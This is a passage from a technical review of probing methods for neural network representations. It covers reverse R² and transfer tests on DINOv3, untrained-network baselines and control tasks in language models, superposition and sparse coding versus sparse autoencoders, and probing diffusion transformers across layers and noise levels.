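The unexplained variance can also harm a probe. If we train one only on z = 0 and z = 1, many pairs of weights fit perfectly. The smallest pair, which common fitting methods tend to produce, is 0.1 for the first unit and 0.3 for the second. For z = −1, this probe outputs −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8, which has the wrong sign.

Reverse R² has a ceiling. If r of the factors vary independently, a linear function of them can fill at most r directions in activation space, so reverse R² cannot exceed the share of variance in the r largest principal components (the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most). In the example, r is 1 and the largest component is the second unit, with 75% of the variance, so the factor's reverse R² is a third of its ceiling. Dividing reverse R² by its ceiling makes networks easier to compare, but the ratio can mislead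 on its own. If 12 factors filled 12 of 768 equally variable directions, the ratio would be 1 even though the factors explained only 1.6% of the variance.

Spectral concentration tests whether the factors occupy the largest components, regardless of how much of the total variance those components hold. Kutluozen and colleagues keep the top r components, rescale them to equal variance, and average the share of each component's variance that is linear in the factors. In the two-unit example, this average is 0 because the top component is the unit that z cannot linearly predict. For their last diagnostic, transfer, they fit a probe under one condition, such as one drawing style, and test it under another.

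A linear world model scores close to 1 on all of these, so low scores rule one out. However, some of the results below show that high scores aren't enough to establish one.

In the simulation, reverse R² for random networks levelled off near 0.2. It was already only 0.25 for the cosine inputs, so much of the nonlinearity was present before the network processed them. Networks trained to report the coordinates reached 0.99 with a strong penalty on large weights and 0.78 without it, although forward R² was 1.000 in both cases. The researchers suggest that the penalty matters because reading a coordinate from a direction with little variance requires a large weight. Spectral concentration distinguished random from trained networks less clearly. At 1,024 units, it was 0.71 for the random network, not far from the values for the trained ones.

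### DINOv3 on SVG-World

Each SVG-World scene contains four people and two animals. The same layouts appear in two styles, AquaWorld and WestWorld, with 10,000 scenes in each. The probes predict the horizontal position and depth of each figure, 12 factors in total. Every figure moves within its own lane, so the probes don't need to tell the figures apart. The pretrained model is DINOv3, with 768 activations per image, and the random-initialisation baseline is the same architecture with untrained weights.

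| Measure | Activations | Pretrained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward R², fixed penalty | summary token | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Forward R², cross-validated penalty | summary token | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | summary token | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Reverse R² as a share of its ceiling | summary token | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | summary token | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation, same style | average of patches | 0.91 | 0.51 |
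| Correlation, other style | average of patches | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The two rows for forward R² show that a baseline can easily be too weak. The probes are ridge regressions, which minimize prediction error plus a penalty on the squared weights. Activations from untrained networks had 14 to 29 times less variance than those from pretrained ones, so a probe needs larger weights to make the same predictions, and a fixed penalty constrains it more. When Kutluozen and colleagues instead chose the penalty by cross-validation (testing several values on held-out parts of the training data), the gap between the networks shrank from 0.55 to 0.25. Any baseline should get the same tuning as the model it is compared with.

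Even with a fair penalty, probes read these factors less accurately from 768 random features than from DINOv3's features. The difference is clearest for the animals, which are small. With the fixed penalty, forward R² for their positions was 0.87 in the pretrained network and 0.17 in the untrained one.

DINOv3's reverse R² is about ten times the other network's, but at 0.18 it is still low. The part of DINOv3's activity that is not linear in the 12 positions has more than four times the variance of the part that is. This is unsurprising in a general-purpose encoder, whose activations also serve other purposes, and Kutluozen and colleagues didn't expect a value near 1. Among three sizes of DINOv3, forward R² rose from 0.86 in the smallest to 0.91 in the largest, while reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17. The positions were therefore easier to decode in the larger models, even though they accounted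 for a smaller share of the variance.

The paper's most awkward result for probing comes from a control on raw pixels. The researchers shrank the scenes to 32 by 32 pixels, fitted linear probes directly to the colour values, and got a forward R² of 0.995, higher than on DINOv3. One reason may be that a weighted sum of pixels can compute a centre of mass. If each pixel is weighted by its horizontal coordinate, the sum changes steadily as a figure moves, and the lanes help keep the figures apart. The pixels also had a reverse R² of 0.17 and reached 0.42 of their ceiling, compared with 0.31 for DINOv3. These measures therefore show that pretraining helps relative to random weights, which garble the positions, but not that DINOv3's activity is organised around position any more than the pixels already are.

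Kutluozen and colleagues regard transfer between styles as their strongest evidence of learned structure. The correlation between predicted and true positions falls when the style changes, but it falls about as much for untrained weights, so pretrained weights still score higher. A correlation of 0.65 can overstate a probe's accuracy, because correlation ignores errors of scale and offset. When the researchers repeated the test on the summary token and rescaled the predictions for the new style, R² was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other. Not every model shows the advantage from pretraining. For CLIP, the correlation across styles was 0.34 with pretrained weights and 0.31 with untrained ones. For ResNet-50, it was 0.27 with pretrained weights and 0.46 with untrained ones, though the researchers treated that network separately because they hadn't calibrated the normalisation layers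 of its untrained version.

### Where untrained weights score higher

On other datasets, reverse R² can be much higher for the untrained network than for the pretrained one. In the table below, the pretrained value comes first in each pair. CelebA is a set of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes.

| Dataset | Encoder | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | DINOv3 | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
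| dSprites | CLIP | 0.30 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.25 / 0.20 |
| 3D Shapes | DINOv3 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| 3D Shapes | CLIP | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.25 / 0.91 |
| MPI3D | DINOv3 | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |
| MPI3D | CLIP | 0.76 / 0.51 | 0.14 / 0.09 | 0.41 / 0.09 |
| CelebA | DINOv3 | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.07 |
| CelebA | CLIP | 0.41 / 0.12 | 0.19 / 0.11 | 0.28 / 0.11 |

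This result again comes from the images. A 3D Shapes picture contains one object in a plain room, and a few factors such as wall colour determine most of its pixels. Reverse R² on the raw pixels is 0.84. Random networks that stay close to their input keep this structure. On dSprites and 3D Shapes, most of the variance in the untrained DINOv3's features lay in only about two to four directions. A high reverse R² can therefore come from a simple dataset. The untrained networks also passed a version of the unseen-combination test on 3D Shapes, with R² of 0.96 and 0.97 when half the combinations of two factors were left out of the probe's training data.

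Reverse R² also depends on how the factors are coded. On 3D Shapes, the untrained DINOv3 leads by 0.56 when hues are coded as points on a circle and the object's shape is left out. When every factor is coded as a single number, the pretrained network leads by 0.08. The same change turns CLIP's small lead on MPI3D into a deficit. In the other four pairings of model and benchmark across the three synthetic benchmarks, the sign of the gap stayed the same under all three codings tested.

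A low reverse R² also doesn't mean that a network represents a factor badly. In the two-unit example, z alone determines every activation, yet reverse R² is only 0.25 because the activations lie on a curve. The measure is also low for a factor stored along a low-variance direction, although later layers could amplify it. Under superposition, a linear probe can fail even when the network encodes its factors linearly, which is the opposite of the problem with random features, where probes are accurate. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge these limits and recommend reporting their measures alongside probe accuracy, for a specified list of factors.

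### Untrained networks and control tasks in language research

Language researchers met the same problem some years earlier. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) probed LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text word by word. With all the labelled data, probes on an untrained LSTM were only 3 percentage points less accurate at identifying parts of speech than probes on the best trained one, and 8 points less accurate on a finer set of grammatical tags. With 1% of the data, probes on the untrained LSTM did worse than a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag. Zhang and Bowman concluded that probes on untrained networks mostly memorise which words go with which tags. In a direct test, random weights preserved the identity of nearby words better than any trained network did.

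In these comparisons, Zhang and Bowman reported the best layer of each model, trained or untrained, so the baseline was also a maximum. Any paper that reports a maximum accuracy should have the same kind of baseline. The best of 24 layers in a trained network, for example, should be compared with the best of 24 layers in an untrained one, because selecting the best layer biases both scores upward.

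One untrained network is also only one random draw. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a significance test that compares a finding with results from networks of the same architecture with randomised weights. The title refers to a study in which a dead fish appeared to show brain activity because the analysis tested many brain locations without correcting for the number of tests. In the paper's demonstration, probes on a fully randomised BERT predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative with better than trivial accuracy. If the finding is a maximum over layers, the test would also have to take the maximum over layers in every random network.

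Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the network and randomised the labels. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it as the label for every occurrence of that word. A probe can solve this control task only by identifying the word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

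On the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, a linear probe correctly predicted 97.2% of real tags and 71.2% of random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Both probes memorised a great deal, but the larger one could have reached its almost identical accuracy on real tags mostly by memorising.

Control tasks can distinguish a trained network from an untrained one even when probes are about equally accurate on both. Linear probes tagged 96.6% of words correctly from ELMo's second layer and 96.3% from an untrained network that shared ELMo's word embeddings, but their selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo's layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Word identities were harder to read from the trained layer, so Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe must have relied more on something else that the layer encodes.

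The untrained baseline helps detect a different error, which is crediting training with information that the network only passed on from its input. Selectivity can't rule this out because it compares two tasks on the same activations. The untrained network's selectivity of 20.6 would look respectable to a reader who didn't know the network was untrained.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language because the best solution is pure memorisation. For example, *love* can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on a control task and so looked unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested otherwise. It questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. A representation that makes words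 easy to identify also makes their random labels easy to learn.

Belinkov notes that the method suits properties of single words and is harder to apply elsewhere. Researchers have to decide what a probe might memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles the real labels among hidden states at the same position in a language model's chain of reasoning. A probe that has learned only the position therefore does no better than its control. All 50 of the paper's main probes beat their controls.

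A probe on compositional images might memorise the compositions. A control task can test for this by randomly labelling four of the eight combinations of colour, shape and size A and the other four B. If the activations are a sum of a colour vector, a shape vector and a size vector pointing in independent directions, the eight combinations lie at the corners of a box. A flat boundary can then produce only 14 of the 70 possible labellings, so a linear probe usually fails the control task. If the network instead has one switch per composition, as in the earlier example, a linear probe can produce all 70. The probe's accuracy on colour would be 100% in both networks, but its selectivity would be zero only in the network with switches.

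### Measuring how hard the probe has to work

A probe's final accuracy also doesn't show how much data or how large a classifier it took to reach that accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this effort by treating the probe as a way to compress the labels. In its setup, two people have the activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. A label to which the probe assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send.

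In their "online" version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. Each label in the first block takes log₂ K bits for K classes, because no probe has been trained yet. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block, repeating this until all the labels are sent. The description length is the total number of bits sent.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels. Each takes one bit to encode before the probe is trained and 0.152 bits afterwards, when the probe always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. If ten labels are enough to train the probe, the total is about 10 + 990 × 0.152 = 160 bits. If it needs 500, the total is 500 + 500 × 0.152 = 576 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the regularity in the second case is much harder to find. An alternative "variational" version counts the bits needed to describe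 the probe's weights, so a complicated probe has a higher total.

On ELMo's embedding layer, which uses no context, probe accuracy was 93.7% for real parts of speech and 96.3% for Hewitt and Liang's random ones. Selectivity was therefore negative, because the probe did better on the task that only tests memorisation. The online description lengths were 173 kilobits for the real labels and 302 for the random ones, so the real labels were much easier to learn. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten different probe settings. Accuracy was higher on the random task in eight of them, but the random labels never had the shorter description length.

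Small accuracy gaps between trained and untrained networks also look larger when measured by description length. Voita and Titov replaced the weights above ELMo's embedding layer with random matrices. Part-of-speech accuracy from the first layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online description length grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. The probe on random features was still accurate, but it needed much more data. The online and variational versions of the measure can rank the networks differently. For coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the online description length was 55 kilobits for the second trained layer and 65 for the random one, but the variational length was slightly shorter for the random layer, at 54.3 kilobits against 56.8.

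Neither high selectivity nor a short description length shows that training created the regularity. A factor that is easy to read from raw pixels would also have a short description length, and only a comparison with the pixels or an untrained network would show that the encoder hadn't added the regularity.

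## Superposition: linear representations that linear probes fail to read

Superposition can make a linear probe fail even when a linear representation exists. Under superposition, a network stores more factors than it has activation dimensions, so the factors' directions overlap. Random features can cause the opposite error by making a probe accurate without a linear representation.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, study this case with the model

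y = Az

where z lists the strengths of the factors, y is the activation vector, and each column of A is the direction of one factor. There are d_z factors and only d_y activations, with d_z larger than d_y, but at most k factors are active (nonzero) in any input. An entry of z therefore stands for something an input can lack, such as "red" or "dog", and not for colour in general, which every object has.

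*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that y = Az. This doesn't imply linear accessibility, which means that for each factor i there is a probe vector b whose output b·y is within a tolerance ε of z_i for every input considered.

### Three factors in two dimensions

Suppose three factors have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and their strengths lie between 0 and 1. The activations are then

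y = (z₁ − z₃, z₂ − z₃)

which is linear in the factors. A linear readout of z₁ would have to output 1 for the first direction and 0 for the other two. But every point in the plane is a combination of the second and third directions, so a readout that is 0 on both is 0 everywhere. The same argument rules out a readout for z₂ or z₃.

A probe can still make no errors on some combinations of factors. Suppose exactly two factors are active at a time, and the probe must detect whether z₁ is above ½. Following Barin-Pacela and colleagues, we train it on inputs where factors 1 and 2 or factors 2 and 3 are active, and withhold the pair 1 and 3. When factors 1 and 2 are active, y = (z₁, z₂), so the boundary has to be the vertical line y₁ = ½. When factors 2 and 3 are active, y₁ is never positive, so the same line correctly gives "no" and the probe is right on every training input.

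On the withheld pair, y₁ = z₁ − z₃, so the probe outputs "yes" only when z₁ exceeds z₃ by more than ½. If the strengths are uniformly distributed, it outputs "yes" for an eighth of the inputs, although "yes" is correct for half. Accuracy is 62.5%, and every error is a false negative. Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive a formula for other layouts. For example, it gives 75% for three directions 120° apart, with the first twice as long as the others.

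Adding the third pair to the training data would not solve the problem, because the correct boundary for z₁ is vertical above the horizontal axis and diagonal below it, and a straight line cannot follow that bend. For z₂, the boundary already bends within the two training pairs, so a linear probe fails even on the combinations it was trained on.

One factor may be linearly decodable even though the whole set is not. If we change the third direction to (0, −1), the activations become (z₁, z₂ − z₃). The first activation is z₁ itself, while factors 2 and 3 cancel when they are equally strong. Garg and colleagues explain that in general, a factor's probe vector has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other factors. Those directions don't have to be perpendicular to each other.

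### Recovering z by assuming that few factors are active

In the original layout, take an input from the withheld pair with z = (0.75, 0, 0.5). Its activations are (0.25, −0.5), and the probe wrongly answers "no" because 0.25 is below ½. The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount t to all three strengths leaves the activations unchanged. The possible solutions are

(0.25 + t, −0.5 + t, t)

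No strength can be negative, so t is at least 0.5. At most two strengths can be nonzero, so t is exactly 0.5, which recovers the true z. This procedure requires the directions but no training examples of the pair. It is nonlinear because the factor it sets to zero depends on the activations.

For larger problems, sparse coding looks for the list of strengths h that minimises

½‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here W is the dictionary, a matrix whose columns are the assumed directions. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of y. The second is λ times the sum of the absolute strengths, and it pushes most of them to exactly zero. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use the FISTA algorithm, which runs separately for every input. It starts from h = 0, adjusts all the strengths to reduce the reconstruction error, shrinks them towards zero, and repeats the last two steps 100 times or more.

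Recovery is possible only if two different lists with at most k active factors never produce the same activations. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, so it is enough that any 2k columns of A are linearly independent. (The small example violates this condition and works only because its strengths can't be negative.) Practical algorithms need a stronger condition: A must roughly preserve the lengths of all vectors with at most 2k nonzero entries. Random directions very probably do so when

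d_y ≥ C k ln(d_z/k)

for some constant C, which was about 2 in the experiments.

A linear probe needs more dimensions because every other active factor adds interference to its output. Garg and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions needed to keep the error below ε for every possible combination grows almost as fast as k². Adding an offset and an activation function to the probe hardly changes this.

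For a million factors with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical transformer has 4,096, which would be enough for nonlinear recovery but far too few for linear recovery. Both estimates set unknown constants to 1, and using the experimental value of C would double the nonlinear estimate. The linear estimate is less reliable, because its theorem requires ε to be above √5·k^(3/2)/√d_z, which is about 2.2 here, while the strengths are at most 1. The figure of 20,000 is therefore a guide to how fast the requirement grows, not a proven minimum for such a model.

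The k² requirement also covers the worst combinations, which may be rare. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that, for random directions and one fixed set of active factors, a number of dimensions proportional to k log d_z is very probably enough for a linear readout. Without noise, the bound is (2k/ε²) ln(2d_z/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. In the example above, with ε = ½ and δ = 1%, this is still about 15,000 dimensions, though Vompa describes the bound as conservative. The bound also assumes that the probe points along the factor's own direction, but a probe fitted to data with missing combinations may not.

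### Probes, sparse autoencoders and sparse coding compared

Most of the experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues use no trained network. They draw A at random, generate z, and compute y. The label is whether z₁ is above ½. In the training data, factor 1 appears only with partners from the first half of the list of factors, while inputs without factor 1 can contain any of the others. In the test data, factor 1 is always active and all its partners come from the second half. Training therefore includes every factor, but never factor 1 together with a partner from the second half.

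One method, the sparse autoencoder, is a popular tool for finding interpretable features in language models. It learns a dictionary and an encoder, usually a single linear layer followed by a threshold function, which outputs h in one pass. Training adjusts both to reconstruct the activations. Another method, DL-FISTA, learns its dictionary by alternating between running FISTA with the current dictionary and updating the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error. The researchers then trained the same kind of linear classifier on each method's h, while the ordinary linear probe took y as input.

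With 100 factors, ten of them active, and 47 activations, the linear probe reached an accuracy of 0.68 on the withheld combinations. DL-FISTA reached 0.88 once it had 1,000 training samples, while the sparse autoencoders stayed below the linear probe even with 100,000 samples. In a second series, with 5,000 samples and up to 500 factors, DL-FISTA scored 0.92 and the linear probe 0.83. FISTA with the true dictionary scored about 0.97 in that series at every size up to 10,000 factors, so the information was recoverable from the activations.

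The change in combinations between training and test may not explain all of the linear probe's errors. Half the test labels are "yes", because factor 1 is always active, but the share is lower in training, which biases a classifier towards "no". With 10,000 factors, a single linear readout scored a random "yes" case above a random "no" case about 93% of the time, even on the withheld combinations. This suggests that many of its errors could come from a badly placed cut-off.

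At the same size, linear probes failed almost completely to recover the whole set of factors, with an average correlation of 0.07 between their outputs and the true strengths on familiar combinations. If the factors are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the average R² of the best linear probes equals the number of activations divided by the number of factors, d_y/d_z. The rule that gives 47 activations for 100 factors gives about 138 for 10,000, so the average R² is 1.4% and the average correlation can't exceed 0.12. Each factor is off in 99.9% of the inputs, and the small amounts of interference in all those inputs add up to more than its rare signal. When the factor is on, as in the test data, the same interference is small compared with its strength.

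### Encoder or dictionary?

The sparse autoencoders could have failed because the encoder picks the wrong strengths or because the dictionary has the wrong directions. To find out which, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each autoencoder's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. Recovery hardly improved. The average correlation with the true factors was about 0.15 to 0.4 with either encoder, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for DL-FISTA. They conclude that the learned dictionary is what limits recovery.

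Direct comparisons with the true directions support this. At 100 factors, the average cosine similarity was above 0.9 for DL-FISTA and 0.93 for the TopK autoencoder, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. The other autoencoders scored lower. Correcting the lengths of the dictionary's columns didn't help, so the errors were in their directions. At 5,000 factors, DL-FISTA and the autoencoders both failed, with similarities of 0.2 to 0.35. Learning a large dictionary is therefore an unsolved problem for sparse coding as well.

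A dictionary can reconstruct activations well without containing the true directions, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) states that the true dictionary is unique among equally economical ones if the data cover every combination of features. A compositional test violates this condition by design, although DL-FISTA's success at small sizes suggests that full coverage isn't always necessary.

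In the conference proceedings abstract, Barin-Pacela and colleagues instead blame the encoder and state that running FISTA on an autoencoder's dictionary "substantially improves" accuracy on new combinations. In the preprint's abstract, they say that replacing the encoder doesn't close the gap, though in an appendix they report consistent gains from replacing it. For these autoencoders, the encoder-swap experiment and the measured directions support the dictionary explanation more than the encoder one.

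The encoder itself may still be a limitation. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O’Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2025) proves that a standard encoder can't perform accurate sparse inference even in cases that other methods can solve. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave the encoder in the three-factor example an extra layer of 256 units, it recovered the training combinations almost perfectly but assigned every input from the withheld pair to one of the pairs in the training data.

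### Costs and evidence from real models

The synthetic data satisfy the assumptions of sparse coding because activations are exactly linear in the factors, there is no noise, and the directions are random. In a real network, nobody knows the true factors or how many are active at once. If too many are active, no method can guarantee recovery. The researchers estimate that with 4,096 activations and ten million factors, the limit is about 185 active at once.

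Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested activations from two language models on eight text classification datasets. On Pythia-70M, sparse coding with a learned dictionary was the only unsupervised method that did better than a probe on the raw activations. On Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding beat TopK autoencoders on all eight datasets. The Gemma result is weaker because *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) had already found that adding sparse autoencoders to simple baselines brought no consistent gain. The tasks also test ordinary classification, so they provide little evidence about new combinations.

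Sparse coding also takes a lot of computation. According to the paper's formula, the number of multiplications in each FISTA step is proportional to the square of the dictionary's size. For Pythia, with 512 activations, 2,048 dictionary columns and 200 steps, this is roughly 800 times the work of a one-layer encoder. DL-FISTA and the autoencoders took similar times to train up to 1,000 factors, but beyond that DL-FISTA took as long as 6,000 seconds.

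### Reading a low accuracy

A low linear-probe accuracy can mean that the attribute is absent from the activations, that the network encodes it nonlinearly, that its direction overlaps with others, or that the probe had too little data. Further experiments can help tell these causes apart. The table gives the result to expect if only one cause is present.

| Cause | Linear probe with more labelled data | Larger probe with ample data on all combinations | Linear probe on inputs with fewer active factors |
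|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute absent | stays low | stays low | stays low |
| Nonlinear code | stays low | improves | changes little |
| Overlapping directions | stays low | improves | improves |
| Too little probe data | improves | improves | may improve |

If a larger probe succeeds, the attribute is present in the activations, but it could be encoded either nonlinearly or along overlapping linear directions. In the three-factor example, a small neural network trained on all three pairs could learn the bent boundary even though the activations are linear in the factors. The gap between linear and two-layer probes on FSprites could also come from overlap. Absence is the hardest of the three explanations to establish, because a still larger probe or a better dictionary might find the attribute.

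The last column is the most direct test for overlap, but it needs inputs that differ only in how many other factors are active. Crowded scenes rarely meet that condition. Overlapping directions could explain why the colour probes on CLIP's image embeddings did worse in scenes with ten objects, but objects in those scenes also cover each other and take up fewer pixels, so the encoder may have captured less about each one.

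## Diffusion transformers: probing by layer and noise level

When researchers probe an image generator, a low accuracy can have one more cause, because they add noise to the image before running the network. A diffusion transformer is a transformer trained to remove noise. To make a training example, we mix a clean image x with random noise ε of the same size:

z = (1 − α)x + αε

The noise level α is 0 for a clean image and 1 for pure noise. In one common version, the network receives z and α and predicts the velocity, x − ε, which points from the noise towards the image. To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise and takes many small steps in the predicted direction, lowering α each time.

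If a pixel has a clean value x of 0.8 and a noise value ε of −0.4, then at α = 0.5, z is 0.2 and the velocity is 1.2. Lowering α by 0.1 moves the pixel by 0.12, to 0.32, and five such steps take it from 0.2 to 0.8. A real network can't recover x exactly. At high noise, its best prediction is an average over the many images that could have produced z, so it predicts again after every step. Some networks predict x or ε instead of the velocity. The three targets are interchangeable once z is known, since the velocity also equals (x − z)/α, here 0.6/0.5 = 1.2.

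To probe a diffusion transformer, researchers add noise to a labelled image and run the network once, without generating anything. Besides a layer and a way of pooling the tokens, they have to choose the noise level and the class label or text prompt to give the network.

### When the label leaks into the activations

Most diffusion transformers receive a label or prompt along with the noisy image, and this label changes the activations regardless of what the image shows. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of an image-dependent part and a label-dependent part. A probe trained on correctly labelled images could then use only the label-dependent part and be 100% accurate even at α = 1, where z contains nothing of the image.

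Leakage is a particular problem for combined attributes. A prompt such as "small blue triangle" supplies all three factors at once. If each word adds roughly the same vector in every prompt, a probe can even pass a test on compositions it was not trained on. This result is no evidence of how the network represents images.

The usual remedy is null conditioning, which means giving the model a "null" label instead of the real one when probing. Many diffusion models are already trained with this null label in a small share of examples, because classifier-free guidance, a popular sampling technique, compares predictions made with and without the label. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (Liang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) used null conditioning on image models trained without the label 10% of the time. For video generators that take text, *Gen4U* (King,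 Mahendran and colleagues, 2026) used one generic prompt, "A video of a scene", for every video. Using an empty prompt instead made no significant difference.

Probe accuracy under null conditioning may not reflect what the network represents when it follows a prompt, because a network given the class label may not need to infer the class from the image, as it must without a label. Researchers who probe the network with its prompt can test for leakage by running the probe on pure noise, where accuracy should be at chance, or by supplying wrong labels and checking whether the predictions match the label or the image.

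Another solution is to compare only samples that share the same conditioning. In *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners*, Zhang, Leng and colleagues (2026) probed models that plan a car's path by removing noise from it. For each traffic scene, a planner produced 16 candidate paths from different random noise, and a linear probe predicted which would turn out best. The researchers subtracted the average of the 16 feature vectors from each one to remove whatever the scene adds equally to all of them, so the probe couldn't do well just by recognising an easy scene. In a planner called Alpamayo, probes on the initial noise ranked candidates at close to chance. After a single pass through the network, probes ordered 64.7% of pairs correctly with one camera and 59.2% with four.

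### One probe for each layer and noise level

Liang and colleagues investigated why diffusion transformers that work directly on large patches of pixels do well when they predict the clean image but fail when they predict the velocity. They argue that because the velocity contains the noise, a network that predicts it has to carry the noise through every layer to the output. It does this in the residual stream, the running sum of vectors to which every layer adds its results. Clean patches are much simpler, with 8 directions out of 768 accounting for 90% of their variance, compared with 668 for the velocity.

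If this is right, the networks that carry the noise should have less readable hidden states. To test this, Liang and colleagues trained 12-block transformers on ImageNet for 200 epochs and froze them. They fitted a separate linear probe after each of the first 11 blocks at noise levels of 25%, 50% and 75%, which makes 33 probes per model. Each probe used this procedure:

1. Add noise to an image and run the network with the null label.
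2. Rescale each token's vector to a standard size and average the 256 tokens.
3. Fit a linear classifier from the 768 averaged activations to the 1,000 ImageNet classes, using all 1.28 million training images and fresh noise in each of 40 epochs.
4. Test it at the same noise level on the 50,000 validation images, with three different draws of noise.

The table gives the accuracies after block 11 as percentages, and chance is 0.1%. The last column shows FID (Fréchet inception distance), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. SiHC is the researchers' design, which gives each small region of a patch its own residual stream. The models in the last two rows generate DINOv2 features, which a separate decoder turns into pixels.

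| Model | 25% noise | 50% noise | 75% noise | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, predicts clean image | 25.3 | 27.5 | 22.8 | 10.2 |
| Pixels, predicts velocity | 5.4 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 139.8 |
| Pixels, predicts velocity, SiHC | 25.5 | 27.8 | 22.9 | 8.1 |
| DINOv2 features, predicts clean features | 80.2 | 80.1 | 80.1 | 5.5 |
| DINOv2 features, predicts velocity | 81.1 | 81.1 | 80.9 | 16.6 |

The pixel models fit the explanation. Predicting the velocity made the class much harder to read, and giving the noise more room made it easier to read again. In the first and third rows, accuracy was highest at 50% noise rather than 25%, probably because a network given an almost clean image can pass most of it on unchanged and has less need to identify what it shows.

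Probe accuracy also depends on depth. At 50% noise, the best of the 11 probes on the model that predicts clean pixels reached 35.1%, compared with 27.5% after block 11, the last layer measured. With 50,000 test images, the standard error is only about 0.2 points, so selection bias from picking the best layer can't explain the gap. Two papers could therefore report these different accuracies for the same model if one gave the maximum and the other gave the last layer's result.

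Probes reach far higher accuracy on the DINOv2 models, but most of that accuracy comes from the input. Probes on the noisy DINOv2 features, before the transformer had processed them, reached 80.5% at 50% noise. The transformer that predicts velocity improved on this by only 0.6 points, and the one that predicts clean features scored slightly lower. We would need the same control on noisy pixels to know how much the pixel models add to their input.

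A probe can be this accurate even when half the input is noise because averaging the tokens removes most of the noise. At α = 0.5, the noise in each activation has a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging 256 independent values divides that by 16, to about 0.03, but preserves the class information that all the patches share. Noise that would hide a detail in a single patch can therefore have almost no effect on a probe trained on averaged tokens.

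A class can also be hard to read for reasons other than noise. Liang and colleagues trained more models on "whitened" patches, rescaled so that every direction had the same variance. In the late layers of these models, activations differed much more between images than between noisy copies of the same image. The hidden states therefore distinguished the images well, but a linear probe's accuracy at sorting them into classes stayed low.

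### Information spread over patches

The effect of averaging is clearest in video. King and colleagues probed Veo3, Google's video generator, on Something-Something V2, a set of short clips showing 174 actions. Some classes are hard to tell apart, such as pouring something into a container and pretending to pour it. Their linear probe averages the tokens over space and time before classifying, while their attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily. The linear probe did best at about 60% noise and 70% of the way through the network, and the attention probe at about 30% noise and 80% of the way through.

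King and colleagues suggest that at lower noise, the information about the action becomes specific to certain patches and scattered across the frame. Averaging over tokens works well for widespread information but poorly for such local detail. Suppose a clip has 100 tokens, each with independent random variation of standard deviation 1. If every token carries a signal of strength 1, their average has a signal of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a ratio of ten. If only one token carries the signal, the average has a signal of 0.01, a tenth of the standard deviation. An attention probe that puts all its weight on that token gets the full signal of 1, equal to the standard deviation.

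The attention probe also has more parameters, about 6 million compared with 1 million. King and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole reason for its advantage, because it was hardly better than the linear probe at 90% noise in the early and middle layers. That argument is not conclusive, because extra parameters might help only where the information is present. A nonlinear probe of the same size on the averaged tokens would be a better control. It is still plausible that access to all the tokens helps, since Huang and colleagues' probes on DINOv2 also did much better with all the patch tokens than with the summary token.

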